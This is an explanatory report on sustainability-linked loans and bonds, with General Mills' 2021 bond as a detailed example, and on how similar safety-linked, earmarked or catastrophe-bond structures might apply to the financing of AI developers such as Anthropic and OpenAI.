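# Sustainability-Linked Loans and Bonds as a Precedent for Safety-Linked Finance of AI Developers

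## How sustainability-linked loans and bonds work

Sustainability-linked loans and bonds are debts whose cost to the borrower depends on whether it meets a stated environmental or social target. A power company might promise to cut its emissions per unit of electricity by a certain year, and agree to pay its lenders more interest if it fails. The borrower may spend the money on anything. With green bonds and other use-of-proceeds bonds, the issuer reserves the money for named kinds of project, and the interest rate stays the same whatever happens afterwards. A safety-linked instrument would be a loan to an AI developer, or a bond issued by one, whose cost depends on whether the developer meets stated safety targets.

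Most AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. These policies are largely voluntary, and a developer can rewrite its own, as some have. The reason to try safety-linked debt is that a borrower cannot change a debt contract alone, and the contract sets in advance what the borrower owes for missing a target. The amount may be small, and the borrower may choose to pay it, since the clause does not forbid missing the target. But if the borrower does miss it, the money is due on a known date, and the people who would receive it have a reason to check.

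### Coupons, margins and basis points

A bond is a loan that a company raises from many investors, who can later sell their pieces of it to one another. The company, called the issuer, receives the principal, pays interest on it (usually twice a year) and repays it on the maturity date. The interest rate is called the coupon, and on most corporate bonds it never changes. An investor who buys the bond later may pay more or less than its face value, so their return, called the yield, can differ from the coupon.

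The interest rate on a typical corporate bank loan is the sum of a market reference rate, which changes over time, and a margin, which the bank sets according to how risky it thinks the borrower is. With a reference rate of 4% and a margin of 1%, the borrower pays 5%. If the reference rate falls to 3%, the margin stays at 1% and the borrower pays 4%.

The interest rate adjustments in sustainability-linked debt are small fractions of a percentage point, so lenders measure them in basis points (bp). One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or $10,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

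### A bond in detail: General Mills, 2021

On October 5, 2021, General Mills, the American food company, agreed to sell $500 million of notes with a coupon of 2.25%, maturing on October 14, 2031. U.S. Bank is the trustee, representing the bondholders, according to General Mills' *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the US securities regulator. The notes are ordinary corporate debt except for one clause, which raises the coupon by 25 basis points, to 2.5%, if the company misses an emissions target.

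Every such clause starts with a key performance indicator (KPI), the quantity to be measured. Here the KPI is the company's scope 1 and scope 2 greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, mostly by burning fuel. Scope 2 covers the emissions from producing the electricity and other energy it buys. The bond leaves out scope 3, which covers all other emissions, from the farms that grow the oats to the lorries that deliver the boxes.

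The sustainability performance target (SPT) is the value the KPI must reach. General Mills undertook to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by at least 21% from a 2020 baseline of about 747,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Its target was therefore roughly 590,000 tons or less.

Before the sale, General Mills paid for a second-party opinion, an outside review of how well the KPI and target fit the market's voluntary principles, which are published by the International Capital Market Association, a trade body. ISS ESG's *Second Party Opinion (SPO)* (2021) found the bond in line with those principles. It rated the target ambitious compared with other food companies' targets and the Paris climate goals, but "less ambitious" compared with the company's own past performance. It also noted that scope 1 and 2 made up only about 4% of the company's emissions. A 21% cut in that 4% lowers total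 emissions by less than 1%. In its announcement, General Mills (2021) linked the bond to progress toward a 30% cut across the entire value chain by 2030. An investor who read only the announcement could easily have overestimated the emissions cut that the coupon depended on.

The test covers emissions over the whole financial year that ended on May 25, 2025, the observation date. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) gives the same day as the target date. General Mills then had until March 30, 2026, fifteen days before the step-up date of April 14, to send the trustee a certificate signed by its officers. Because the company pays interest in arrears, investors would have received the first larger payment only on October 14, 2026, almost seventeen months after the tested year ended.

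The certificate had to confirm that General Mills had met the target and had received an assurance letter from an outside verifier. In this market, assurance means a check after issue that the reported KPI figures are right. The coupon would rise unless General Mills proved its case on time, so a late certificate or a missing letter would have cost the company as much as a missed target. This burden of proof matters for safety-linked terms because the opposite rule would require investors to prove a miss, and they have less information than the company.

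The last part of the mechanism is the coupon step-up. When the annual rate rises from 2.25% to 2.5%, the company's half-yearly payment rises from $5.625 million to $6.25 million.

| Payments by General Mills | Target met | Target missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine half-yearly payments, April 2022 to April 2026 | $5.625m each | $5.625m each |
| Ten half-yearly payments, October 2026 to April 2031 | $5.625m each | $6.25m each |
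| Final payment with principal, October 2031 | $505.625m | $506.25m |
| Total interest over ten years | $112.5m | $119.375m |

A miss would therefore cost $1.25 million a year for five and a half years, or $6.875 million in all. Feldhütter and colleagues reach the same annual figure. Discounted at the bond's coupon rate, those payments were worth about $5.8 million on the day of the sale, a little over 1% of the amount borrowed. The headline figure of 25 bp somewhat overstates the penalty, because the higher rate applies to only eleven of the twenty interest periods. Averaged over the bond's life, the penalty is 13.75 bp a year.

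The target is tested only once. Had General Mills missed it in fiscal 2025 and hit it a year later, it would still have paid 2.5% until 2031. Because it met the target, it could let emissions rise again immediately afterward without paying bondholders more. Issuers and investors can make this less rigid by agreeing on several targets with several observation dates. Many bonds also carry a call option, the issuer's right to repay early, which can end a step-up before maturity.

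According to a version of General Mills' *Global Responsibility Report 2026* (2026) marked as a draft, scope 1 and 2 emissions in fiscal 2025 were about 355,000 tons. That was 55% below the company's 2020 baseline, which it has restated upward, and 52% below the original baseline. The company cleared the target by a wide margin, and if it delivered its certificate on time, the coupon stayed at 2.25%. Almost nothing changed in the fuel it burns, and scope 1 emissions rose slightly, from 332,000 to 339,000 tons. Scope 2 emissions dropped from 461,000 to 16,000 tons because General Mills switched how it sources electricity, largely by acquiring renewable energy certificates, which entitle a buyer to count power as renewable. Investors may have had a different kind of change in mind, but the switch satisfied the KPI as written.

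### How a loan differs

A sustainability-linked loan has the same components as a sustainability-linked bond, but the borrower negotiates the contract privately with a bank or a small group of banks. Outsiders often learn the size of the loan and the general subject of the targets, but not the target values or how much the interest rate changes if the borrower meets or misses them. By contrast, the issuer of a bond has to disclose its terms to all potential buyers.

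A clause called the margin ratchet adjusts the loan's price. Typically the agreement sets a target for each KPI in each year of the loan, and the borrower's results for one year determine the margin for the next. The margin can usually move both ways. A borrower that meets its targets pays a few basis points (bp) less, one that misses them pays a few more, and one with mixed results may pay the standard margin. On a $100 million loan with a ratchet of 5 bp in each direction, the best and worst outcomes differ by 10 bp, or $100,000 a year. Each adjustment lasts one year, so a borrower that misses its targets can earn the discount back the next year. The coupon on a sustainability-linked bond can rise if the issuer misses its targets, but it seldom falls if the issuer meets them.

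Many of these loans are revolving credit facilities. The banks commit to lend up to a limit, and the company draws and repays as it likes, paying the full margin on what it has drawn and a small fee on the rest. Large companies often keep these facilities in reserve and draw little, so a ratchet on the margin barely changes what they pay. Some agreements also adjust the fee on the undrawn amount, but by less. A drafter who wants a ratchet to matter therefore needs to consider how much the borrower expects to draw before choosing the number of basis points.

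General Mills also had a sustainability-linked loan. The company reported that in April 2021 it renewed a five-year, $2.7 billion revolving facility and tied the pricing to emissions from its own operations and its use of renewable electricity. Feldhütter and colleagues describe a $1 billion sustainability-linked loan to the company with a maximum penalty of 10 bp, which may be a different facility. On a $1 billion loan, the full penalty would have cost $1 million a year on top of the bond's $1.25 million, and the two together would have added about half a percent to the company's interest bill.

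The KPIs in these contracts also overlap. Switching to renewable electricity improves the revolving facility's second measure, and it improves the first by lowering scope 2 emissions, which also account for most of the change in the bond's KPI. One decision about buying power could therefore determine the result of all three tests, and two lenders who each think they have added an incentive may be tracking the same thing.

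Loans are also much easier to renegotiate than bonds. A handful of banks can agree that a target no longer makes sense and amend it. Bondholders are scattered and change from week to week, so amending a bond's terms usually requires a formal vote or an offer to buy the bonds back. In a field that changes as fast as AI, it helps that lenders can update a loan's targets to reflect new tests and capabilities, but they can just as easily excuse the borrower from meeting those targets.

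### The market so far

Banks arranged the first sustainability-linked loans around 2017. Most accounts date the bond market from 2019, when Enel, the Italian power company, sold a bond linked to its growth in renewable power. Feldhütter and colleagues start a year earlier because they count every bond that Bloomberg labels as sustainability-linked. By that count, issuers sold 722 bonds worth $273 billion between 2018 and early March 2024, averaging about $380 million. Half came from Europe, a third from Asia and 12% from North America. Loans are harder to count because many of their terms stay private.

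Greenhouse gas emissions are the most common KPI in these bonds, followed by renewable energy. Many issuers instead chose to maintain or raise an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating from an agency. Fewer set workforce targets, such as the Brazilian pulp producer Suzano's September 2021 target of at least 30% women in leadership roles by 2025. Nearly all the penalties are coupon step-ups, but some bonds require the issuer to make a donation or buy carbon offsets, so bondholders receive nothing from the penalty.

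Investors in that last group of bonds gain no cash from a miss, so any extra price they pay must reflect the label itself. Feldhütter and colleagues compared these bonds with ordinary bonds from the same issuers and found that investors accepted a yield 1.9 bp lower. This is the label premium, the saving an issuer makes because investors value the sustainability label. On a $500 million bond it comes to about $95,000 a year, a thirteenth of what General Mills would have paid annually for a miss. But the issuer gets this saving whether or not it meets its target, so an issuer confident of success can expect to keep the saving and never pay the penalty.

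Bond issuance peaked in 2021 and has declined since. Enel missed a target and triggered step-ups in 2024. IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough*, an article for European pension investors, reports that the market had setbacks and some signs of progress in 2025, and that issuers will set more realistic targets after a string of missed ones. That may bring borrowers back, but it helps investors only if the new targets still require borrowers to do something they would not have done anyway.

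## Whether lenders have leverage over AI developers

A lender can put a safety term only into a loan that the developer wants. The best-documented case is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it had to publish its finances before listing its shares in November 2026. It has raised most of its money by selling shares and owes banks little. Much larger loans finance the chips it rents, but other companies are the borrowers. Banks could therefore do little at present to change Anthropic's conduct through interest margins, and its suppliers have more leverage.

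### Where the money comes from

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its initial public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares, according to *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (The Financial Express, 2026), so the company received roughly $91.6 billion before fees. Even before the offering, it had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments as of June 30, according to the registration statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

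The bank debt is small by comparison. Mint's *Anthropic may expand credit line beyond $10 billion* reports that in 2025 Anthropic obtained a five-year revolving credit facility of $2.5 billion from a group that included Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Barclays. By September 2026 the facility stood at about $3 billion, and the banks then raised it to $15 billion. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the margin over the benchmark rate depends on Anthropic's credit rating, at 75 bp for an A rating and 125 bp for BBB-, the lowest investment grade. This is a kind of margin ratchet, tied to a credit rating instead of a KPI. If the facility were fully drawn, the 50 bp difference would cost Anthropic $75 million a year. But Anthropic's holdings in June were more than eight times the full $15 billion, so it has little reason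 to draw on the facility.

OpenAI is still private and discloses less. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises* reports that OpenAI's October 2024 revolving credit facility was $4 billion, with an option for $2 billion more. In July 2026 Bank of America added $520 million, which took the total above $5 billion. Mint described the existing facility as undrawn. According to CNA's *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*, the loan made Bank of America one of OpenAI's largest lenders as the company sought a valuation above $1 trillion.

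Suppliers offer Anthropic much more credit than banks do. At the end of June it owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares instead of being repaid in cash. It had the option to issue another $77 billion to Amazon, Google and Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips. Broadcom's commitment is $42 billion, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains how it works. An Anthropic subsidiary rents chips from Broadcom and owes a fee each quarter. Anthropic can cover the fee by giving Broadcom a note, and the interest is added to the principal every quarter, so no cash changes hands. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it is 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period".

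The biggest debts pay for chips. Banks and investment firms lend the money to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one transaction, rather than to Anthropic. The vehicle buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. The first such deal, which The Business Times calls Big Sky, raised $35 billion, with Apollo and Blackstone as financiers. On October 26, 2026, Broadcom announced another for $63 billion. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior loans, and Blackstone has committed to part of the junior ones.

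Data-centre developers also borrow. In the summer of 2026 banks were discussing $15 billion of debt for Nexus Data Centres, which was planning a Google-backed site in Texas for Anthropic. Anthropic's own commitments under leases that had not yet begun, mostly for computing capacity, rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321 billion six months later.

### Which terms these contracts already contain

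News and web searches found no safety or responsible-AI term among the covenants (the promises a borrower makes in a loan agreement) of Anthropic's revolving facility. This is weak evidence that no such term exists, because the searches did not cover the text of the credit agreement, OpenAI's contracts, or the bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. A drafter could start with the credit agreement that Anthropic filed as an exhibit to its registration statement.

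The publicly known performance terms concern revenue. The Breach Period on Broadcom's notes begins if Anthropic fails to meet revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), relaying a Fortune report. Broadcom may then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, though Anthropic redacted the targets.

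These terms could work against a safety-linked term. A developer that delays a model until its safeguards are ready gives up revenue in the meantime, and if it then misses the revenue conditions, its new notes cost more. Anthropic has made such a choice at least once. It disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

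Anthropic would lose more from issuing a single $1 billion note in a Breach Period than from missing a safety target with a 25 bp step-up, the size General Mills accepted. With quarterly compounding, the note would accrue about $93 million of interest in its first year at 9% and about $136 million at 13%, a difference of about $43 million. The safety step-up would cost $37.5 million a year if Anthropic drew the full $15 billion facility. Anyone drafting a safety term should therefore ask for the borrower's revenue-linked terms before choosing the penalty.

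### Which company a term would bind

A contract binds the companies that sign it, and in AI finance the company that signs the loan often does not train the models.

| Borrower | Example | Effect of a missed safety target |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic's revolving facility | The developer pays more interest |
| Parent company | SpaceX's bonds | The parent pays more and must press its AI subsidiary to improve |
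| Owner of chips or data centres | The $63 billion chip vehicle | The vehicle pays more, and the developer pays only if the lease raises its rent |
| Shareholder in a developer | SoftBank's loan against its OpenAI stake | The shareholder pays more, and the developer owes nothing |

Lending directly to the developer is simplest, but the drafter still has to identify the right legal entity. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) names Anthropic, PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, contrasts its single corporate entity with OpenAI's several, but an Anthropic subsidiary rents the Broadcom chips. A safety term should therefore cover every company in the group that trains or releases models. Otherwise the group could move the work to a company outside the contract and keep the lower rate.

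When an AI developer belongs to a larger company, AI may be a small part of what lenders finance. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all train models, but they repay their bonds mainly out of advertising, retail and cloud computing. Oracle matters to AI chiefly as an owner of data centres. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, under the name SpaceX.AI LLC. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), this subsidiary also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. A safety term in a SpaceX bond would need to specify whether it covers only the models SpaceX trains or also those that tenants train on SpaceX's machines.

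The companies that own chips and data centres borrow the most for any one developer, but they have the least say over safety because they cannot run an evaluation or delay a release. For a safety term in their loans to affect the developer, the lease would have to pass the extra interest on as higher rent and require the developer to report its results to the lenders. The lease would also have to be hard for the developer to leave. Under the SpaceX agreements, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so a developer that disliked a safety term could look for another supplier.

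SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has borrowed $10 billion against its shares in OpenAI. The loan requires SoftBank to post cash or repay early if the value of those shares falls sharply, according to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*. A serious safety failure at OpenAI could trigger that clause, but SoftBank would have to pay, not OpenAI.

### Whether lenders could insist

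Banks lend to AI developers partly to win more lucrative business. When Anthropic was arranging its larger facility, it asked the most active banks for about $1.25 billion each and the next tier for about $1 billion. Mint reported that several banks hoped to win roles in the share offering by joining. Underwriting a very large offering can earn banks hundreds of millions of dollars in fees, far more than the margin on an undrawn credit line. Bank of America had previously turned down OpenAI's request for credit, and as recently as 2025 its executives doubted that companies spending so heavily could sustain their business models, according to Yicai's *美银向OpenAI提供5.2亿美元授信额度 希望在IPO中争取一席之地* (2026), a Chinese business news report. It extended the credit in 2026 in the hope of a place in OpenAI's offering. A bank that insisted on a safety term would probably have lost its place to one that did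 not.

Anthropic has completed its IPO, so banks are no longer competing for a role in it. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), so its banks still have a reason to be accommodating if they want a role in its offering.

Lenders may gain more leverage later because these companies have promised to spend so much. Anthropic put its total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at about $900.9 billion in November. Its cash, investments and available credit came to $146.6 billion at the end of September. Together with the proceeds of the offering, that covers roughly a quarter of the commitments, and the rest has to come from revenue or new financing. Some of the commitments are ceilings or depend on conditions, so Anthropic may end up spending less. Even so, it warned in its filing that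 it may need more financing sooner than it had expected.

Anthropic is likely to seek some of that money in the bond market. The Business Times notes that an investment-grade rating would give it access to insurers and pension funds, the main buyers of high-grade corporate bonds. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, within weeks of listing, and their price dropped immediately. Investors who remember that loss may bargain harder over the next deal. Anthropic's first bond sale is a better time to propose a safety term than its revolving facility was, because the company would actually be taking the money. The banks' position will weaken if two of the three main rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade, because the facility then requires them to give up their guarantees and security.

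Listing also brings disclosure, which lenders need to set and check targets. But US securities rules let a company withhold contract details that it treats as private and considers immaterial. Anthropic redacted chip prices and revenue targets on that basis. It might do the same with a safety target, in which case the public would know that the clause exists but could not judge whether the target is demanding.

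Lenders resist risks they cannot price, but so far they have asked someone else to cover those risks. *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first version of SoftBank's loan stalled and that talks resumed only when SoftBank offered its own corporate guarantee. Big Sky followed a similar pattern. Broadcom guarantees the senior debt, which pays 5.75%, while about $4.4 billion of junior debt bears Anthropic's credit risk and pays 8.5%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. The rating agency KBRA placed Anthropic one notch below investment grade, working from limited financial disclosures.

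The junior lenders have a stronger reason to care how Anthropic behaves, because the senior lenders can look to Broadcom. In the $63 billion deal, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has agreed to cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for, up to about $43 billion. That gives Broadcom a large financial interest in Anthropic's conduct, and it could write a safety term into its lease or its notes. But Broadcom also competes for chip sales with Nvidia, which supports the financing of some of Nvidia's own customers, so Broadcom has a reason not to use its leverage for safety.

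Lenders have one advantage over shareholders because their rights come from a contract and do not depend on votes. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Amazon and Alphabet own about 11% and 10% of the company, but their shares are non-voting. Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote a safety policy through.

### The academic case and its limits

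Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that financial incentives can support regulation by making AI risk a cost to the companies that create it. They examine insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. They do not include lending, but they do not present their list as complete, and a lender's checks before a loan are a form of due diligence.

They value a risky AI investment with a standard formula:

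RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

The risk-adjusted value of an investment is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose a lender with a λ of 0.5 expects to earn 6% on a loan to a developer, with a standard deviation of 4%. The loan is worth as much to the lender as a risk-free return of 4%. If better safeguards reduced the standard deviation to 3.6%, the value would rise to 4.2%, and the lender could lower the interest rate by 20 bp and be no worse off. In principle, then, a lender has a financial reason to reward safety, but only up to the amount by which safety raises the loan's value. If the lender has a solid guarantee from Broadcom, Anthropic's safeguards barely affect the standard deviation, so the lender could justify almost no discount.

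The formula counts only the lender's own gains and losses, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. Harm to outsiders counts only if it causes the lender a loss, for instance when a lawsuit leaves the developer unable to repay. They add that investors tend to underestimate risk during periods of hype, and do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. In their property example, insurers raised premiums on buildings exposed to natural disasters, and owners fitted new roofs to negotiate better rates. The insurers had good reason to reward the new roofs because they would have paid for the damage, but a lender to an AI developer would bear only a fraction of the damage from a serious accident. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone, so neither price can reflect that risk.

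A term meant to reduce harm to the public therefore needs lenders who will accept a lower return for it. The 1.9 bp label premium that Feldhütter and colleagues found would be worth about $2.9 million a year on $15 billion of debt.

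## Choosing between earmarked proceeds and performance-linked terms

Investors who would give up some return to make AI safer could buy use-of-proceeds bonds, such as green bonds, or performance-linked bonds, such as sustainability-linked bonds. They could also buy event-linked bonds, which work like insurance because they lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens. Insurers have used these bonds, usually called catastrophe bonds, since the 1990s to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

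| | Use-of-proceeds bond | Performance-linked bond | Event-linked bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the issuer undertakes | To spend the money on named projects | To reach a target or pay more | To pay a high coupon in return for cover |
| What changes the payments | Usually nothing | A missed target | A defined disaster |
| Who bears the cost | Nobody | The issuer | The investors |
| Possible use in AI | Funding safety research | Putting a price on unsafe conduct | Compensating victims |

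### What a green bond commits the issuer to

Green bonds are the largest test of earmarking, with about $2.9 trillion outstanding (Demski, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Growth of the green bond market and greenhouse gas emissions*). The issuer describes the projects it considers eligible, sells the bond and assigns the proceeds to those projects. It then publishes an allocation report, which typically gives the amount spent on each type of project, the locations, and results such as megawatt-hours generated. US companies have no common format for these reports. In *Green Bond Reporting*, Hunt looked for reports on 155 dollar-denominated green bonds that US companies sold between mid-2019 and mid-2022, and found no report for almost 10% of them.

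Bondholders can seldom enforce an issuer's green promises. *Green Bonds; Empty Promises* (Curtis, Weidemaier and Gulati, 2023) examined nearly 1,000 green bonds. Only 28% of the 2022 prospectuses held the issuer to any green promise, and 61% disclaimed a duty to invest the money in a green way, according to Axios' *The trillion-dollar greenwashing market* (2023). *Enforcing Green-Bond Commitments* (Hunt, 2026) reviewed 42 newer bonds from US companies and found that enforceable commitments were rare to nonexistent.

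Issuers have a practical reason to refuse to make breaking the green promise an event of default. Bondholders could then demand immediate repayment, and cross-default clauses in the company's other debts could let those lenders do the same. Hunt therefore proposes two remedies that stop short of default. A coupon step-up would compensate investors who keep their bonds, and a put option would let the others sell theirs back to the issuer. Similarly, AI developers would probably reject any safety term that could make all their debt due at once.

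Even an issuer that spends the proceeds as promised may change nothing, because money is fungible. Suppose a utility has $500 million in cash and plans to spend $500 million on a wind farm and $500 million on a gas plant. It sells a $500 million green bond, assigns the proceeds to the wind farm and pays for the gas plant with its cash. The allocation report is accurate, but the utility would have built both plants with an ordinary bond. The coupon also stays the same when the gas plant opens and the utility's total emissions rise.

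Lam and Wurgler (2024), in *Green Bonds*, looked for this pattern in the first green bonds of 86 US companies, and could trace the proceeds for 60 of them. About 30% of the proceeds refinanced ordinary debt, 32% expanded projects already under way, and 33% started projects similar to ones the issuer already had. Only 2% paid for a project with a green feature that was new to the issuer. Investors did not seem to prefer novel projects, since green funds and indices were no more likely to choose the bonds that funded them.

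Their test is strict because it compares each issuer with its own past. A wind-power company's tenth wind farm would not count as novel, even though it might replace coal. Some people in the market also defend refinancing. In BNN Bloomberg's *Green Bonds Aren't Driving New Climate Action in US, Study Says* (2024), Nneka Chike-Obi of the ratings firm Sustainable Fitch noted that property companies typically use bonds to refinance. A builder that refinances a finished project can use the cash for the next one. But an investor who wants a bond to cause something new cannot rely on the green label to find one.

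### Whether green-bond issuers cut emissions

Companies often emit less relative to their revenue after issuing green bonds. Demski and colleagues found that direct emissions per unit of revenue were about 21% lower one year after a company's first green bond. The fall came from carbon-intensive sectors, with no significant change in others. *Green versus Conventional Corporate Debt* (Cortina, Raddatz and colleagues, 2025) found that emissions per unit of income fell by a cumulative total of about 50% by the fourth year after companies took on green debt, but stayed flat or rose after conventional debt. Its definition of green debt includes sustainability-linked loans and bonds, so the result does not show that earmarking works better than performance-linked terms. A company can also halve this ratio by doubling its income while its emissions stay the same.

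The bonds are probably too small to explain such large drops. Pyrgiotakis, Sette and Diaz-Rio Varez (2025), in *The carbon footprint of green bonds*, report that the proceeds average only 3% of the issuer's size. If a company's emissions were spread evenly across its business, a bond of that size could lower them by at most about 3%, by eliminating all emissions from whatever it financed. Demski and colleagues therefore treat a green bond as a signal of a company's wider plans rather than the cause of the cuts. Pyrgiotakis and colleagues also review other studies that find no reduction in emissions.

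Pyrgiotakis and colleagues instead measured the projects behind 280 European bonds. For every €1 million invested, the projects emitted about 27 tonnes of carbon dioxide and avoided an estimated 271 tonnes that would otherwise have been emitted. The calculation credits each bond only with its share of a project's financing, but the company might have built the project without the bond. Two of the three authors work for MainStreet Partners, which supplied the project data. The results suggest that earmarked money can pay for useful projects while barely affecting the issuer as a whole. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, because one unsafe release could matter more than many good research projects.

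### When firms prefer each form

*The Optimal Design of Green Securities* (Barbalau and Zeni, 2021) models a firm that can fund a green project with either a green bond or a performance-linked bond. The project's environmental result is the sum of what the firm does, which investors can verify at a cost, and an uncertain part, which only the firm observes after it has borrowed and can misreport at a cost.

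If the firm cannot misreport, the performance-linked bond is better. A green bond forces the firm to commit to a project before it knows how well the project will work, and to pay for verification up front. A performance-linked bond lets it wait to decide. If the firm can misreport, investors expect inflated results and charge a higher interest rate from the start. Suppose missing the target would cost a firm $1.25 million a year, as it would have cost General Mills, while meeting it honestly would cost $1 million a year and manipulating the figures would cost $300,000. The firm will manipulate them, and investors who foresee this will treat the interest step-up as worthless.

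The model also predicts that the best firms choose performance-linked debt if investors can tell good firms from bad ones. If investors cannot, the best firms choose green bonds to show that they can commit in advance, middling firms choose performance-linked debt, and the weakest issue ordinary bonds. Barbalau and Zeni found that performance-linked issuers had lower credit ratings and higher emissions, which fits the second case. So an AI developer's willingness to issue a safety-linked bond would not by itself show that it is one of the safer developers.

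A later version of the model adds effort that is hard to list as a project, such as using less energy. ECGI's *Cracking the Green Code*, the two economists' summary, explains that a hybrid contract, which rewards results and also restricts how the firm spends the money, is best when manipulation is possible but costly. Verbund, an Austrian utility, issued such a bond in 2021, but few others have followed because contracting on both is complicated and expensive.

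### Earmarking money for AI safety

An AI developer could use a safety bond much as the utility used its green bond. Leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). A developer with a $400 million safety budget could sell a $400 million bond, assign the proceeds to that budget and use the money this freed to train a larger model. The bond's coupon would stay the same even if the developer then released that model without adequate safeguards.

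The drafter could require the developer's total safety spending to exceed the previous year's audited figure by the amount of the bond. But the developer would still decide what counts as safety research, and it could include work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell, such as getting it to follow instructions more reliably. Earmarking is more useful for something that an outsider can inspect and that the developer would not otherwise buy, such as a secure facility for storing its models.

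A performance-linked term can influence decisions that no project budget covers, including how long a developer tests a model and whether it delays a release. But developers run many of their own tests, and a developer can easily improve its results by choosing the questions or stopping testing early. In Barbalau and Zeni's model, performance-linked debt works worst when results are easy to manipulate. A hybrid of the two structures could make manipulation harder. For instance, a $1 billion bond could reserve $50 million for outside evaluators whose findings determine the coupon. This would work only if someone other than the developer chose the evaluators.

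### Bonds that pay out after an AI disaster

In a catastrophe bond, investors put money into a special purpose vehicle, which holds it in safe assets. The insurer or other sponsor pays the investors a high coupon. If a defined event, called the trigger, occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the principal to cover the losses. Otherwise investors get all of it back at maturity. In 2023 the insurer Allianz bought three years of cover against European windstorms this way, with a trigger tied to an index of the whole industry's losses. The market is well established, with more than $61 billion outstanding, according to KBRA.

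AI Frontiers proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds and pay a coupon that depends partly on how safely they operate. An independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" would score each developer's safety practices and set a surcharge that could rise or fall over the life of the bond. Without the surcharge, the bond could weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, since investors would bear part of the loss. Rewards for reducing risk are new even in the established catastrophe bond market. According to GARP (2025), a risk managers' association, the first bond with such a feature was Cape Lookout Re, which covers storm losses in North Carolina and appeared only after earlier attempts had failed.

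AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and would demand an extra four to six times that amount for taking an unfamiliar risk. The coupon would therefore be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is small next to Anthropic's cash and investments, so the company could pay such claims itself. The safety incentive would also be small. If the index lowered one developer's coupon from 14% to 10% on $100 million of cover, the developer would save $4 million a year.

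A separate 2026 proposal for "AI risk bonds" also holds investors' principal in escrow and uses it to compensate victims. Each developer defines its own trigger, accredited auditors rate its risk management, and investors use the ratings to decide what yield to demand. The proposal includes a formal model of that yield. If p is the probability that the trigger occurs and investors lose everything when it does, the return they require is

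R = −(1/a) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−ar)) / (1 − p)]

Here r is the risk-free return and a measures investors' aversion to risk. Both returns include the principal, so r is 1.04 when the risk-free rate is 4%. With a equal to 1, investors would demand about 7.8% if p were 2% and about 5.9% if better safeguards halved p to 1%, saving the developer about 190 bp a year. The yield investors demand would change with auditors' ratings, but in the model, the developer's cost is fixed when it sells the bond. A later downgrade would lower the bond's market price without costing the developer more until it borrowed again. The surcharge AI Frontiers proposes would raise the developer's cost sooner.

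The hardest part is defining the trigger. AI Frontiers considers three options:

- Court-awarded damages identify who was responsible, but victims may wait years. A case can also settle first, as the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Meta did in August 2025.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set threshold, would allow quick payment. But no one knows which events reliably indicate a catastrophe.
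- Total AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes over which company was at fault, but careful developers would then share the cost of careless ones.

The AI risk bond proposal lets the developer define which disasters trigger the bond, on the grounds that any fixed list would soon be out of date. It expects investors to demand a higher yield if the trigger is too narrow. But under the proposal's own formula, a narrower trigger lowers the probability that investors lose their money, so they would accept a lower yield. A developer could therefore cut its borrowing cost by defining disaster so narrowly that the bond would almost never pay victims.

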